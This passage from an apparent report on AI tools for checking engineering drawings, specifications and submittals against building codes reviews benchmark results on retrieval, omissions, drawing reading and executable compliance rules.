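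For 66 of the 70 questions, the document states the answer outright, as with the cable diameter. The other four required the model to combine provisions or reason about a condition, and Samsami and Sayed rightly draw no conclusion from so few. They also limited each search to the document that contained the answer. On a real project, the tool may first have to work out whether the answer is in the code, a referenced standard or one of two specifications. The rates of 7 to 19 percent therefore describe one of a review tool's easier jobs, although newer and larger models might do better.

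### Faithful answers that leave something out

Azad and colleagues tested GEMS-RAG on the US traffic-sign manual, scoring faithfulness and completeness separately. They ran 12 models on 150 questions, of which 60 relied mainly on text, 30 on tables, 30 on figures and 30 on a mixture. Overall scores ranged from 85.1 to 88.1 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

On the text questions, Claude Fable 5 averaged 99.3 percent for faithfulness, meaning that the evidence supported almost everything in its answers. Only 75 percent of the answers earned full credit, which required perfect marks for correctness, completeness, faithfulness and citation. Completeness averaged 89.5 percent. Azad and colleagues report that the model lost most of its marks by omitting definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and seldom by reaching a fundamentally wrong conclusion.

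Across all question types, 80 percent of the answers earned full credit, including 29 of the 30 answers to questions that the manual does not answer. For the 120 questions that the manual does answer, 91 answers (76 percent) earned full credit.

In one of the benchmark's questions, an omission could reverse a compliance verdict. On a multi-lane road with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, the manual lets agencies use the smaller regulatory signs intended for single-lane roads, except for the STOP sign, which must still measure 36 by 36 inches. An answer that gave only the general permission would be faithful to the manual, but a reviewer who relied on it would pass an undersized STOP sign. A firm that tests its tool only for faithfulness would miss this kind of error.

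The search probably causes some omissions. The top five passages included at least one relevant passage for 87 to 88 percent of the questions. Azad and colleagues also report that the evidence was "sufficient" for 93.3 percent of questions, but their definition requires only one relevant passage, one required page or one required figure. If a rule and its exception are in different passages, finding either one meets this definition. The 93.3 percent rate therefore does not show how often the model received everything it needed. On average, fewer than half of the passages it received were relevant.

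The choice of retrieval method made a large difference. Azad and colleagues compared GEMS-RAG with three existing methods, using three models. Its full-credit rate was 48 to 50 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. So a firm cannot judge a product only by which model it uses, because the same model may leave out far more when it works with a weaker search.

GPT-5.6, a language model, did most of the grading in this experiment by comparing each answer with a reference answer, and people checked only its low-confidence grades. GPT-5.6 had also helped to build the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 then audited the grading records and reported 85 percent confidence in them, but it had written the answers being graded. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that this does not replace an independent human check and recommend that a sample be reviewed by a second person who knows the manual.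 The results are good evidence that omissions outnumber inventions, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Finding every requirement that applies

A tool could answer every question correctly and still miss a breach because nobody asked about it. An inspector who asks about the diameter of a cable has already noticed that the diameter might matter, but someone reviewing a drawing has to work out what to ask. To check a door, for example, they have to realise that the standards may regulate its width, fire rating, direction of swing, threshold and glass, and then find each requirement.

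Small gaps also add up when many requirements apply to an item. If 20 requirements apply and a tool has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. An overlooked requirement does no harm if the item happens to meet it, but a clean result does not mean that the tool has checked every requirement.

*DesignQA* (2024), the benchmark based on the Formula SAE racing rules, has 1,449 questions that draw on the rulebook and on design data from a student team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its look-up task, the model receives a rule number and must reproduce the rule word for word. Rule V.1.2, for example, sets a minimum wheelbase of 1,525 mm. In its listing task, the model must name every rule relevant to a topic such as suspension, and those rules are scattered across several parts of the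 rulebook.

Both tasks use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the listing task, precision is the share of listed rules that belong on the list, and recall is the share of relevant rules that the model found. The look-up task uses the same formula on the words of the rule. A perfect answer scores 1.

Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues ran their MCERF system on the benchmark and compared it with simpler approaches. The table shows some of their results.

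| Method | Model | Reproduce a named rule | List all relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rulebook | GPT-5-mini | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Simple retrieval | GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Simple retrieval | GPT-5-mini | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Whole rulebook | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| MCERF, page images | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| MCERF, page images | GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| MCERF, page images and keyword search | GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.55 |

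Simple retrieval scored only 0.14 to 0.19 on the look-up task with the GPT and Claude models, and two other models did worse. This seems to conflict with Samsami and Sayed's finding that retrieval performed almost as well as giving the model the full document. The difference is probably due to the wording of the questions. "What diameter tie off cable is used for fall protection?" shares words with the right passage, and dense search can match their meaning, whereas a rule number has almost no meaning to match. The simple system also lost the rulebook's layout when it extracted the text. MCERF searches images of the pages, which preserve the headings and rule numbers, and it nearly solves the task.

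The listing task remains difficult even when the model has the whole rulebook. GPT-4o scored 0.42 with the full text in its prompt and 0.38 with simple retrieval, which suggests that better search alone would not be enough. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues also point out that a search that returns a fixed number of pages is never guaranteed to cover every rule. The highest score, 0.56, came from MCERF with GPT-5-mini. Running the search and the model five times and merging the answers did not improve on that score.

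The listing scores may understate what a current tool could achieve, for two reasons. The scoring penalises a model for listing sub-rules F.11.2.1.a, b and c when the answer key contains only their parent, F.11.2.1, though a human reviewer would be unlikely to object. The models are also modest by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5-mini is a small model that Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues did not test with the whole rulebook. A stronger model with the full text might do considerably better.

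Tools with the same F1 score can also differ in how many applicable rules they miss, which matters a great deal in review. Suppose 20 rules apply to a suspension. One tool lists 10 of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another lists all 20 along with 20 irrelevant rules, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Both score 0.67. The long list wastes some of the engineer's time, but the short one leaves half the applicable rules unchecked. A firm comparing tools should therefore ask for recall separately.

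*MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for search systems, is closer to a reviewer's task. Part of it uses the same racing rules, cut into 700 files. Each query presents a design, and the system must find the rules that bear on it, as a reviewer must. Every design in that part is faulty, so it cannot measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm on a sound one.

### Superseded editions

A tool can find text on the right subject and still make errors because of how organisations write and revise standards. The simplest such error is applying a superseded edition. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that an amendment changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions are almost equally similar to any question about the deadline, so dense search cannot reliably rank the current one first.

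Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, measured this problem with 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation. Twenty of the questions asked about a particular version, such as the status of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a software platform. Ordinary retrieval answered 55 percent of these correctly, because it returned similar passages from several versions. VersionRAG, which labels each passage with its version and searches only the version the question names, answered all 20 correctly.

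The test was small and did not involve engineering standards, but successive editions of building codes also contain near-identical text. Filtering is harder with codes because the filter must be set to the edition that governs. A drawing may not give the edition of every standard it relies on, so someone has to work it out from the contract, the permit date and the adopted code, which may cite an older edition than the one currently on sale. Loading only one edition avoids the confusion on a single project, but a firm that works in several cities may need more than one.

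Huwiler and colleagues also asked ten questions about changes that no change log recorded, such as the version in which a function disappeared. VersionRAG answered six correctly, and neither comparison system answered more than one. An engineer who reuses an old design faces a similar question when a new edition drops or tightens a requirement without listing the change. These results suggest that comparing the two editions directly would be safer than asking a retrieval tool what has changed.

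### Local amendments

Cities often adopt a model code and publish their changes to it separately. Suppose the model code requires sprinklers in storage buildings larger than 500 square metres, and a city's ordinance reads: "In section 9.3, delete 500 and insert 300." A 400-square-metre storage building now needs sprinklers. But the ordinance doesn't mention sprinklers or storage, so a search for either word may return the model code's section and miss the change. The AI would then quote a real clause and wrongly approve the building without sprinklers.

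The model's training is unlikely to make up for the missing amendment. Samsami and Sayed's results suggest that models are much more reliable on widely published rules than on local documents, so a model that doesn't receive the amendment will probably apply the unamended code.

In their Hong Kong fire-code test, Qiu and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without stating that Hong Kong's rules applied. Naming the jurisdiction raised the score in 12 of 14 configurations, by up to 6.25 percentage points. The models were not given the fire code, so the test shows that models confuse jurisdictions when they work from memory, but not whether a grounded tool would combine a code correctly with its amendments.

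A firm can avoid relying on the model for this step by having someone merge the amendments into the code before loading it. The search would then find a single section with the figure of 300. The work is tedious, and someone has to repeat it whenever the city changes its rules.

### Exceptions in another section

The traffic-sign manual requires a plaque reading "ALL-WAY" below each STOP sign at an all-way stop and forbids using a "4-WAY" plaque instead. Suppose a vehicle destroys an old 4-WAY plaque and the road agency replaces it with another. A tool that retrieves only the section on STOP signs will report a breach. But a general section nearly 70 pages earlier allows agencies to replace a damaged non-compliant device with the same kind in limited circumstances, such as when an engineer judges that a single compliant device among non-compliant ones would confuse road users. The new plaque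 may therefore be acceptable.

The general section's exception can apply to the plaque even if the section doesn't mention it, so neither keyword search nor dense search is likely to rank the section highly. A graph of cross-references helps only if one section cites the other. Designers can include the most important general exceptions in every prompt, but they first have to identify which ones those are.

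Azad and colleagues list exceptions among the things their best model left out, but they do not report how many of its lost marks involved an exception or how many of those exceptions were in another section. The closest measurement comes from Chae and colleagues, who withheld one of two linked provisions from a model. Their test shows what a model does after a search has missed something, but not how often searches miss exceptions in practice.

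### Table footnotes

Suppose a concrete standard has a table that requires 40 mm of concrete over the steel reinforcement in outdoor walls, and a footnote raises this to 50 mm within 500 metres of the sea. At the seaside pumping station, a drawing that shows 45 mm meets the figure in the table but breaches the footnote. If the parser stores each row as a separate chunk, the footnote may not reach the model. A parser that ignores formatting may also misread the footnote marker, turning 40 with a raised 1 into 401.

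GEMS-RAG stores tables as images, which is a sensible precaution because an image normally includes whatever is printed below the table. The model still has to detect the marker and connect it with the note.

Claude Fable 5 earned full credit on 90 percent of the 30 table questions in Azad and colleagues' benchmark, a higher share than on any other question type. But many of the published examples involve looking up a value in one cell, such as the minimum passing sight distance at 55 mph, which is 900 feet. The benchmark has no separate score for footnotes. A firm could test footnote handling with little effort by collecting a few dozen table entries whose footnotes change the answer and checking how often its tool includes the note.

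### Order of precedence

The contract for the pumping station might say, "If the documents conflict, the project specification takes precedence over the general specification." This sentence determines whether the galvanized pipe support passes, but it does not mention pipes, supports or steel, so a search based on the contractor's data sheet is unlikely to find it. To reach the right verdict, the model needs the precedence clause and both conflicting requirements.

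One precedence clause affects every check on a project, so the tool's designer can include it in every prompt instead of relying on search to find it. The tool can also search each contract document separately, so that passages from a long general specification do not crowd out a single line in the project specification. These steps make it more likely that the model receives both conflicting requirements. Someone still has to confirm that the model applied the clause correctly, particularly if an addendum has changed the order of precedence.

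Samsami and Sayed restricted each search to one document, and the questions in GEMS-RAG and *DesignQA* each come from a single manual or rulebook. None of these tests required a model to decide which of two conflicting documents prevails, so their scores cannot show how a tool would handle a case like the pipe support.

### Judgment words

Specifications often contain requirements such as "Provide adequate clearance around each pump for maintenance." Grounding can supply the exact sentence, but it contains no figure to compare with the drawing. The right clearance depends on the pump, the tools and how the owner's staff work. A model may still introduce a figure such as 900 mm from its training and cite the clause as the source. The citation would pass an automatic check that the clause exists, even though the clause does not contain the number.

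A better response is a query to the engineer stating what the drawing shows and that the specification sets no limit. Claude Fable 5 succeeded with the unanswerable questions from Azad and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that a model would raise such a query. Recognising that a manual contains no requirement is easier than recognising that a requirement exists but leaves its limit to someone's judgment.

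Benchmarks tend to exclude such questions, because an answer key needs answers that experts accept. When Qiu and colleagues built their fire-code test, they kept only questions that both reviewing experts considered valid. They later set aside another 32 of the 100 open-ended questions because other experts' ratings of the models' answers differed too widely. These exclusions make the remaining scores more reliable, but they probably also remove some cases where a practising engineer would have to use judgment. For words such as "adequate", a firm can get more useful evidence by giving the same drawings to several of its own engineers. If they disagree, the firm should set the tool to return a query for that clause every time.

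## Reading the drawings and submittals under review

Grounding gives the model the text of the standard, but the model must also read the drawing or submittal correctly to compare the two. Much of a drawing's meaning is in its lines and in where items are placed on the sheet. Submittals also contain data sheets, nested tables and scanned certificates.

### A wrong pass with a perfect citation

Suppose a code requires every exit door to have a clear width of at least 850 mm between the frame and the open leaf. At one door, the floor plan gives 910 mm for the opening in the wall and 810 mm for the clear width, so the door is 40 mm too narrow.

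The tool finds the right clause and quotes it exactly. It then takes 910 mm as the clear width and passes the door.

| Question about the finding | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the cited clause exist in the stored standard? | Yes |
| Does the quotation match the clause word for word? | Yes |
| Is this the governing requirement? | Yes |
| Does the number 910 appear on the drawing? | Yes |
| Is 910 at least 850? | Yes |
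| Is 910 mm the clear width of the door? | No |

Better retrieval would not have helped, because the tool already had the right clause. To find the error, someone has to look at where the dimension lines end.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "binding" to mean tying a printed value to the object it describes, which is the step that went wrong here. Their benchmark, *CivilCADBench*, tests how well models read and draw civil engineering drawings. One question asks how far each side anchor of a bridge barrier is from the deck surface. The right answers are 120, 350, 520 and 750 mm. A model can read every digit correctly and still choose 230 mm, a wrong option that is the gap between two neighbouring anchors.

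A misreading changes the verdict only if it moves the value across the limit. If the clear width were 1,000 mm, reading it as 1,100 mm would do no harm. But designers often draw doors, corridors and stairs close to the minimum because space costs money, and a small misreading of those dimensions can reverse the verdict.

### How a drawing reaches the model

A tool can give the model a drawing as extracted text, an image, or both. Text extraction keeps the words and numbers but drops the lines. For the exit door, it would produce "910" and "810" with nothing to connect either number to the wall or the frame.

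An image of a drawing keeps the lines but may lose fine detail. At 200 dots per inch, an A1 sheet is about 6,600 pixels wide, and lettering 2.5 mm high is about 20 pixels tall. If the software shrinks the sheet to 1,600 pixels wide before the model receives it, the lettering is about 5 pixels tall, and a 3 can look like an 8.

Close-ups help models read large drawings. In *LED-BENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 377 questions about 107 large mechanical, architectural and transportation drawings. Adding four overlapping close-ups to the full sheet raised the average accuracy of four models from 36 to 49 percent. Letting the model choose where to zoom gave mixed results. One such method, which picked at most two regions and reread them, raised the average by only 5 points and lowered accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44 to 36 percent. A model that zooms in on the wrong place probably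 gains little from the extra detail.

Legibility is only part of the problem. Li and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers by type of failure. In 12 percent, the model misread a number, word or symbol. In 17 percent, it attached information to the wrong object. The largest group, 47 percent, involved relations between objects, such as which parts connect or which element in one view matches an element in another. In the other 23 percent, the model had most of the evidence but combined it wrongly, for example through an arithmetic error.

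### Text is easier than symbols

In *AECV-Bench* (January 2026), Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues compared how well ten models read text and symbols. The first part of the test has 192 questions about 21 drawings. The best models correctly answered up to 95 percent of the questions about printed text, such as the scale in the title block. The leading models scored between 60 and just under 80 percent on questions about position, such as which rooms adjoin, and did worst on questions that involved counting.

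In the second part, the models counted doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans. The table shows how often the three best models got the count exactly right.

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% |

Kondratenko and colleagues suggest that bedrooms and toilets are easier to count than doors because plans often label them, so a model can count the labels. A door is usually drawn only as an arc and a gap in the wall, and drafting styles vary.

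The counting rules may account for some of the errors. A double door counts as two doors, French doors count as windows, and adjoining windows with no gap between them count as one. The models received these rules, but a model could detect every opening and still misapply the rules. The wrong counts were often close. Gemini 3 Pro's door counts were off by 15 percent on average, or one or two doors on a plan with ten. That may be good enough for a rough cost estimate, but in a compliance check, any door the model overlooks goes unchecked.

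Some values a reviewer needs aren't printed on the drawing. Gautam, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks*, describe an earlier Australian study that compared 172 apartment buildings with state design policies. Trained assistants measured room widths directly from the plans and inferred cross-ventilation from the layout and the positions of windows and balconies. A tool that only reads printed dimensions could not do either. Gautam and colleagues also point out that some plans have no room labels, which removes the text that models seem to rely on.

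### Review tasks on real project documents

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to project review than counting doors does. Its 196 tasks, in nine families, are based on drawings, specifications and submittals from public projects. For many tasks, experts planted a defect in a real document, such as a reference to the wrong detail or a swapped value in a specification. They then compared images of the page before and after to make sure the edit blended in.

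The models worked as agents that could open files, run programs and write their own code. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task once and wrote its findings to a file, which a program compared with the known answer. Complete and correct findings earned full credit, partly correct ones partial credit, and wrong or unsupported ones none.

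Each of the four models worked first with standard tools and then with added tools that parse drawings into text, layout elements and references. The table gives the best score out of 100 that any model reached in each family.

| Task family | Tasks | Standard tools | With parsing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 14 | 60.7 | 85.7 |
| Check a detail's title against what it shows | 15 | 86.7 | 73.3 |
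| Check a callout against the element it points to | 14 | 42.9 | 35.7 |
| Find cross-references with no valid target | 51 | 84.3 | 77.5 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 89.2 | 77.1 |
| Compare the sheet index with the title blocks | 14 | 97.6 | 85.5 |
| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Find conflicts between specification and drawings | 16 | 55.0 | 71.8 |
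| Review a submittal against specification and drawings | 36 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

The models did well when they could follow printed labels from sheet to sheet. A label such as "4/A-501" refers to detail 4 on sheet A-501, and a program can search for that text. The models did much worse at submittal review, the task that would have to catch the galvanized pipe support.

Mankodiya and colleagues report that the agents raised too many findings in submittal review, many of them false alarms. They add that this task calls for professional judgment, so a qualified reviewer might disagree with the answer key. The top score of 23.1 reflects both missed problems and false alarms, so it is not the percentage of breaches the model found.

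Conflicts between the specification and the drawings were easier to find, but the best score was still only 71.8. A typical conflict would be a drawing that calls for galvanized steel where the specification requires stainless. The tool has to find both statements and recognise that they concern the same part. If it misses the conflict, it may check the contractor's submittal against the wrong requirement.

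#### Callouts

A callout is a note with a line leading to the thing it describes. The experts planted defects by changing the words of a note without changing the line or the drawing. Of the 14 callout tasks, two had a defect that the model could find from the text alone, ten required it to follow the line and look at what the line touched, and two had no defect.

All four models found the defects that were identifiable from the text. On the ten tasks that required following a line on the drawing, the average score was 5 percent, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had any success. The agents had often converted the pages to images and inspected them, so the problem was mostly in interpreting the images.

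The agents' choice of tools may have made this harder. In 77 percent of runs in the benchmark, the agent used a program that extracts a PDF's text but loses most of the layout. But the agents that produced images most often did no better on the visual tasks than those that rarely did, which suggests that telling an agent to look at the page would not be enough.

#### What better parsing changed

On average across the four models, the parsing tools added 32.2 points on technical questions about details and 20.8 points on conflicts between specification and drawings. Mankodiya and colleagues conclude that the agents often failed because they couldn't find the right sheet or detail, and did much better once they had it.

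The tools did not help with callouts, where Mankodiya and colleagues report an average loss of 3.6 points. With 14 tasks and four models, that is about two fewer correct answers out of 56. Each model tried each task only once, so the loss could be due to chance. The gain on details is much larger, at about 18 answers out of 56, and all four models improved.

Three of the four people who wrote the paper work at Nomic, which makes the parsing tools and so has a commercial interest in the gains. In its announcement of the benchmark, *AEC-Bench* (2026), Nomic presents the gains as evidence for software built specifically for construction, but also acknowledges that parsing does not solve the callout problem. Nomic has released the tasks and the scoring code, so a firm could repeat the comparison with a competitor's parser.

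The benchmark has other limits. Most families have fewer than 25 tasks, and much of the scoring relies on keywords or a fixed output format. Only two callout tasks are defect-free, which is too few to measure how often a tool would question a correct callout.

### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models read drawings much better than those in *AEC-Bench*. The strongest results come from *CivilCADBench*, published in November 2026. Its 1,800 single-sheet questions each have six options, of which one to four are correct. A model gets credit only if it selects all the correct options and no others, so a random guess would succeed about once in 56 tries.

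| Model | One sheet | A few supplied sheets | A whole set of about 30 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.3% | 43.1% | 8.2% |

In the last column, the models had to find the relevant pages themselves. This made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, but Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that a firm could run on its own computers, failed almost completely. The choice of model matters a great deal for drawings, although Samsami and Sayed concluded that the choice of vendor matters little for questions about a text document.

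GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models, answered 95.7 percent of questions about tables correctly, but only 87.0 percent of questions that depended on which items a count or measurement covers. If its overall error rate on single sheets held across a review with 300 separate readings, about 20 readings would be wrong.

The error rate on real projects could well be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 72 percent of the single-sheet questions correctly in *CivilCADBench*, but averaged only 53 percent in *LED-BENCH*, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, and 49 percent on its architectural drawings. *LED-BENCH* is closer to what a reviewer needs because it has no answer options and gives no credit for incomplete answers. They did not test the GPT-6 models, so it is unclear how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead would remain on that test.

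AI models have also quickly become better at drafting. The architect Gallagher (2026) asked 13 models to turn his sketches of a simple house into a full set of construction drawings, and described the results in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, published on 28 October. No model released before September drew the floor plans without significant layout errors. After written comments and two rounds of marked-up corrections, Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, produced a set he considered good enough for a building permit.

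This is one architect's judgment of one house. Drawing well is also weak evidence of reading drawings well. In *CivilCADBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly answered 60 percent of questions about single sheets, against 72 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 81 out of 100 for redrawing a page, against 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm impressed by a model's drawings should still test whether the model can find a planted error.

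None of these newer results covers submittal review. They make it likely that a current model would beat the March scores on tasks such as callouts, where the difficulty was reading the page. The poor results on submittals also came from weak judgment about which findings matter, and tests of drawing reading barely measure that judgment.

### Scanned certificates and nested tables

Most of these tests also used clean pages. Kondratenko and colleagues chose high-quality plans, Li and colleagues left out severely blurred sheets, and Zheng and colleagues used clean plots, leaving scanned and marked-up prints for later work. But a contractor's submittal may include a certificate that someone has stamped, photocopied and scanned at an angle. Gautam and colleagues list degraded scans and inconsistent symbols among the reasons earlier methods of reading floor plans failed.

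Nested tables can cause errors even on a clean page. Suppose the contractor for the pumping station resubmits the pipe supports in grade 316 stainless steel, which must contain at least 2 percent molybdenum to resist salt. The steel mill's certificate has a column for each element, with the required minimum above the measured value. If the tool reads the upper figure as the measurement, it will report 2 percent for every batch and pass even one that measured 1.6 percent. The error is hard to notice because 2 percent is a plausible value.

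A firm can test for this by scanning 50 certificates whose values it already knows, at the quality it usually receives, and comparing the tool's readings with the real figures. The set should include some certificates with failing values, because a tool that always reports the required minimum would still reach the right verdict on every compliant certificate.

### Highlighting the evidence on the page

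An engineer who looks at the right place on the page can easily spot many of these misreadings. Evidence highlighting shows the engineer where to look by drawing a box around the part of the deliverable that the tool relied on. Nomic, for example, advertises a drawing-review agent that returns its findings as marked-up PDFs with citations.

For the exit door, the engineer would see a box around "910" and could follow the dimension lines to the edges of the wall opening. This might take a few seconds, whereas finding one door on a crowded sheet could use up most of the time available for that verdict. The box should include the dimension lines and any other nearby dimensions, because a box around the number alone would only confirm that "910" appears on the drawing.

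How a tool places the box also matters. A parser can store the position of every word it extracts, and the tool can copy that position, so the box always falls on text the parser found there. If the model estimates the position instead, the box may land on the wrong door. Symbols and lines usually have no stored text, so the tool often depends on the model's estimate to locate them.

Highlighting can't mark what the model did not detect. If the tool misses a door, no box appears around it, and the page looks the same as one where the tool checked every door and found nothing wrong. The same is true of a callout it skipped or a sheet it never opened.

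A tool can show some of these gaps by marking the items it passed as well as those it failed, and by listing every sheet it read. The engineer can then compare the results with an independent list. If the door schedule has 48 doors and the tool reports on 46, two are still unchecked. This comparison does not catch a door that is also missing from the schedule, and the tool cannot mark a second exit that the code requires but the designer never drew.

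## Taking the verdict away from the model: executable rules and second-model checks

Highlighting makes each verdict quicker to check, but the engineer still has to check every one. A stricter design moves most of that work to the start. A language model translates a clause into a rule that a computer can run, a person approves the rule once, and ordinary software applies it to the data from each deliverable. The model no longer gives the verdicts, so the same data always produces the same result.

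Such rules need structured data. Research systems usually take it from a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional model that records properties such as width and material for its doors, windows and rooms. If the tool has to extract the data from a drawing instead, it can still misread the drawing, and even a perfect rule would pass the narrow exit door if the tool got its width wrong.

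### One clause from sentence to verdict

*Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) uses a rule meant to stop people falling out of windows. A simplified clause, worded for this example, might read: "Where the drop outside a window exceeds 72 inches, the sill shall be at least 36 inches above the floor. Windows that open onto a balcony are exempt."

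The language model first splits the clause into parts:

- **Item:** every window
- **Condition:** the drop outside is more than 72 inches
- **Exception:** the window opens onto a balcony
- **Limit:** the sill is at least 36 inches above the floor

The building model in this example records lengths in millimetres, so the rule must convert the limits. An inch is exactly 25.4 mm, which makes 72 inches 1,828.8 mm and 36 inches 914.4 mm. A window fails if

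$$\text{not } B \quad\text{and}\quad D>1828.8 \quad\text{and}\quad S<914.4$$

Here $B$ means that the window opens onto a balcony, and $D$ and $S$ are the drop outside and the height of the sill, in millimetres. The rule also needs an instruction for missing data, in this case to return a query. An engineer compares the rule with the clause, tries it on windows with known answers and approves it. The software then applies it to a new building.

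| Window | Opens onto a balcony | Drop (mm) | Sill (mm) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1,500 | 600 | Pass: the drop is small |
| B | Yes | 6,000 | 100 | Pass: exempt |
| C | No | 6,000 | 950 | Pass: the sill is high enough |
| D | No | 6,000 | 905 | Fail |
| E | No | Not recorded | 905 | Query |

### How a translation error spreads

Suppose the model had rounded 36 inches to 900 mm and the engineer had not noticed. Window D would pass, and so would every exposed window with a sill between 900 and 914.4 mm, on every project that used the rule. A model that reread the clause each time might make this mistake on only some projects. But once someone finds the error in a stored rule, the firm can correct it in one place and rerun the rule on past projects.

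If the rule leaves out the exception, window B fails, and the designer will probably complain. If the rule exempts every window in a room with a balcony, a low window in another wall passes, and nobody has a reason to complain. Users therefore tend to find the errors that cause false alarms, while errors that let breaches through can stay in the library for years.

An exact unit conversion can still give the wrong threshold. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Building Code Review* that ASHRAE 90.1, a US energy standard for buildings, sets a threshold of 25,000 square feet in one edition and 2,300 square metres in the metric edition. Since 25,000 square feet is about 2,323 square metres, a building of 2,310 square metres is above the threshold in the metric edition and below it in the other. Whoever approves the rule has to check which edition governs as well as the arithmetic.

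Generated code may also contain decisions that nobody asked for. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that its system wrote to check motorcycle parking bays. The program's failure message gives the minimum width as 1.2 metres, but the code allows a tolerance of 5 mm, so a bay 1,196 mm wide can pass. A small tolerance may be sensible, because building models contain rounding errors, but an engineer should decide on it. The program is nearly 400 lines long, and an engineer who does not write software is unlikely to find the line that sets the tolerance.

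### Approving a rule by its results

Alnuzha and Bloch's system works inside Revit, a widely used building design program. The designer types a requirement in ordinary words, and the system looks for a matching rule in a knowledge graph. The graph links each stored rule to the regulation it comes from and the building elements it covers. If the system finds a match, it runs that rule's stored code without using the language model again. If not, the model writes new code, the system runs it, and the designer examines the results. Once the designer approves them, the system stores the code for other projects.

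In tests with Gemini 3 Pro, the system matched all 30 requests to the right rule, though it had only six rules to choose from. It then made 20 attempts to write new rules, five for each of four requirements, and 14 gave correct results.

| New rule | Correct attempts out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Concrete beams stay below a maximum ratio of span to depth | 5 |
| Doors are at least 32 inches wide | 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outwards | 3 |
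| Bathroom doors do not hit furniture or plumbing fixtures | 1 |

The system can detect code that doesn't compile, and it gives the model up to three attempts to get it working. Only one of the six failures was a compilation failure. The other five programs ran but gave wrong results, so the designer's approval was the only safeguard against storing them.

The test buildings may also have lacked the cases needed to reveal some errors. Every bathroom door in the test model opened outwards, so a program that passed every door without checking it would have counted as correct. The test of the window rule had a similar gap. Of its 182 windows, 28 passed because they gave access to a balcony, 20 passed because the drop was small, and the other 134 failed. None passed on sill height, so a rule that ignored sill height would have produced the same verdicts.

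Alnuzha and Bloch advise users to plant violations in a test model and confirm that the rule finds them. A firm should also include items just above and just below every limit, and at least one item for each exception. For the window rule, testing sills of 914 and 915 mm would have exposed the rounding error.

Approval doesn't lock the limit either, because the user can change it before each run. A firm can use this to apply its own stricter standard, but someone can also enter a weaker one, so the report should state the value used.

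### Approving the logic and the answers

ARCHER, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, requires more work from experts at the start. They write out the rule's logic in plain text and label the relevant elements of a training building with the correct outcomes. One AI agent then plans a program to apply the rule, another writes it, and a third runs it and compares its output with the experts' labels. The agents repeat this process until every label matches, for up to 30 rounds.

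There are five possible labels. Besides pass and fail, an element can be exempt, need a correction to the building model before anyone can check it, or need a manual check. Anand and colleagues score a program by comparing its labels with the experts':

$$A_\cup=\frac{\text{elements given the same label by both}}{\text{elements labelled by either}}$$

Suppose the experts label four parking bays, and the program labels three correctly but skips the fourth because a column intrudes into it. It scores 3/4, the same as if it had given the fourth bay the wrong label. This scoring suits document review, because a program that skips a breach has also missed a non-compliance.

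Anand and colleagues tested the system on ten hypothetical requirements based on real codes, with 270 labelled elements in buildings that the agents had not worked with. The system scored 0.976 with GPT-5.5 and 0.954 with DeepSeek-v4-flash, which an organisation can run in its own cloud, but only 0.556 with a compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B on a single small machine. A firm that can't send its designs to an outside provider could therefore still get good results, but not yet with every model it can run in its own office.

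The scores are probably a little high, because Anand and colleagues' formula selects the version of each program that scored best on the test building. A firm would have to choose a version before knowing how well it worked on the next project. The scores also combine missed breaches with false alarms, so they don't give the recall a reviewer needs.

Model fees with GPT-5.5 averaged $4.59 per requirement, excluding the experts' time. Thousands of projects can use the same rules for a national building code, but the pumping station's stainless steel clause applies to one contract. An engineer might check every pipe support by hand in less time than it would take to write, test and approve a rule.

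### Other designs, and what their tests covered

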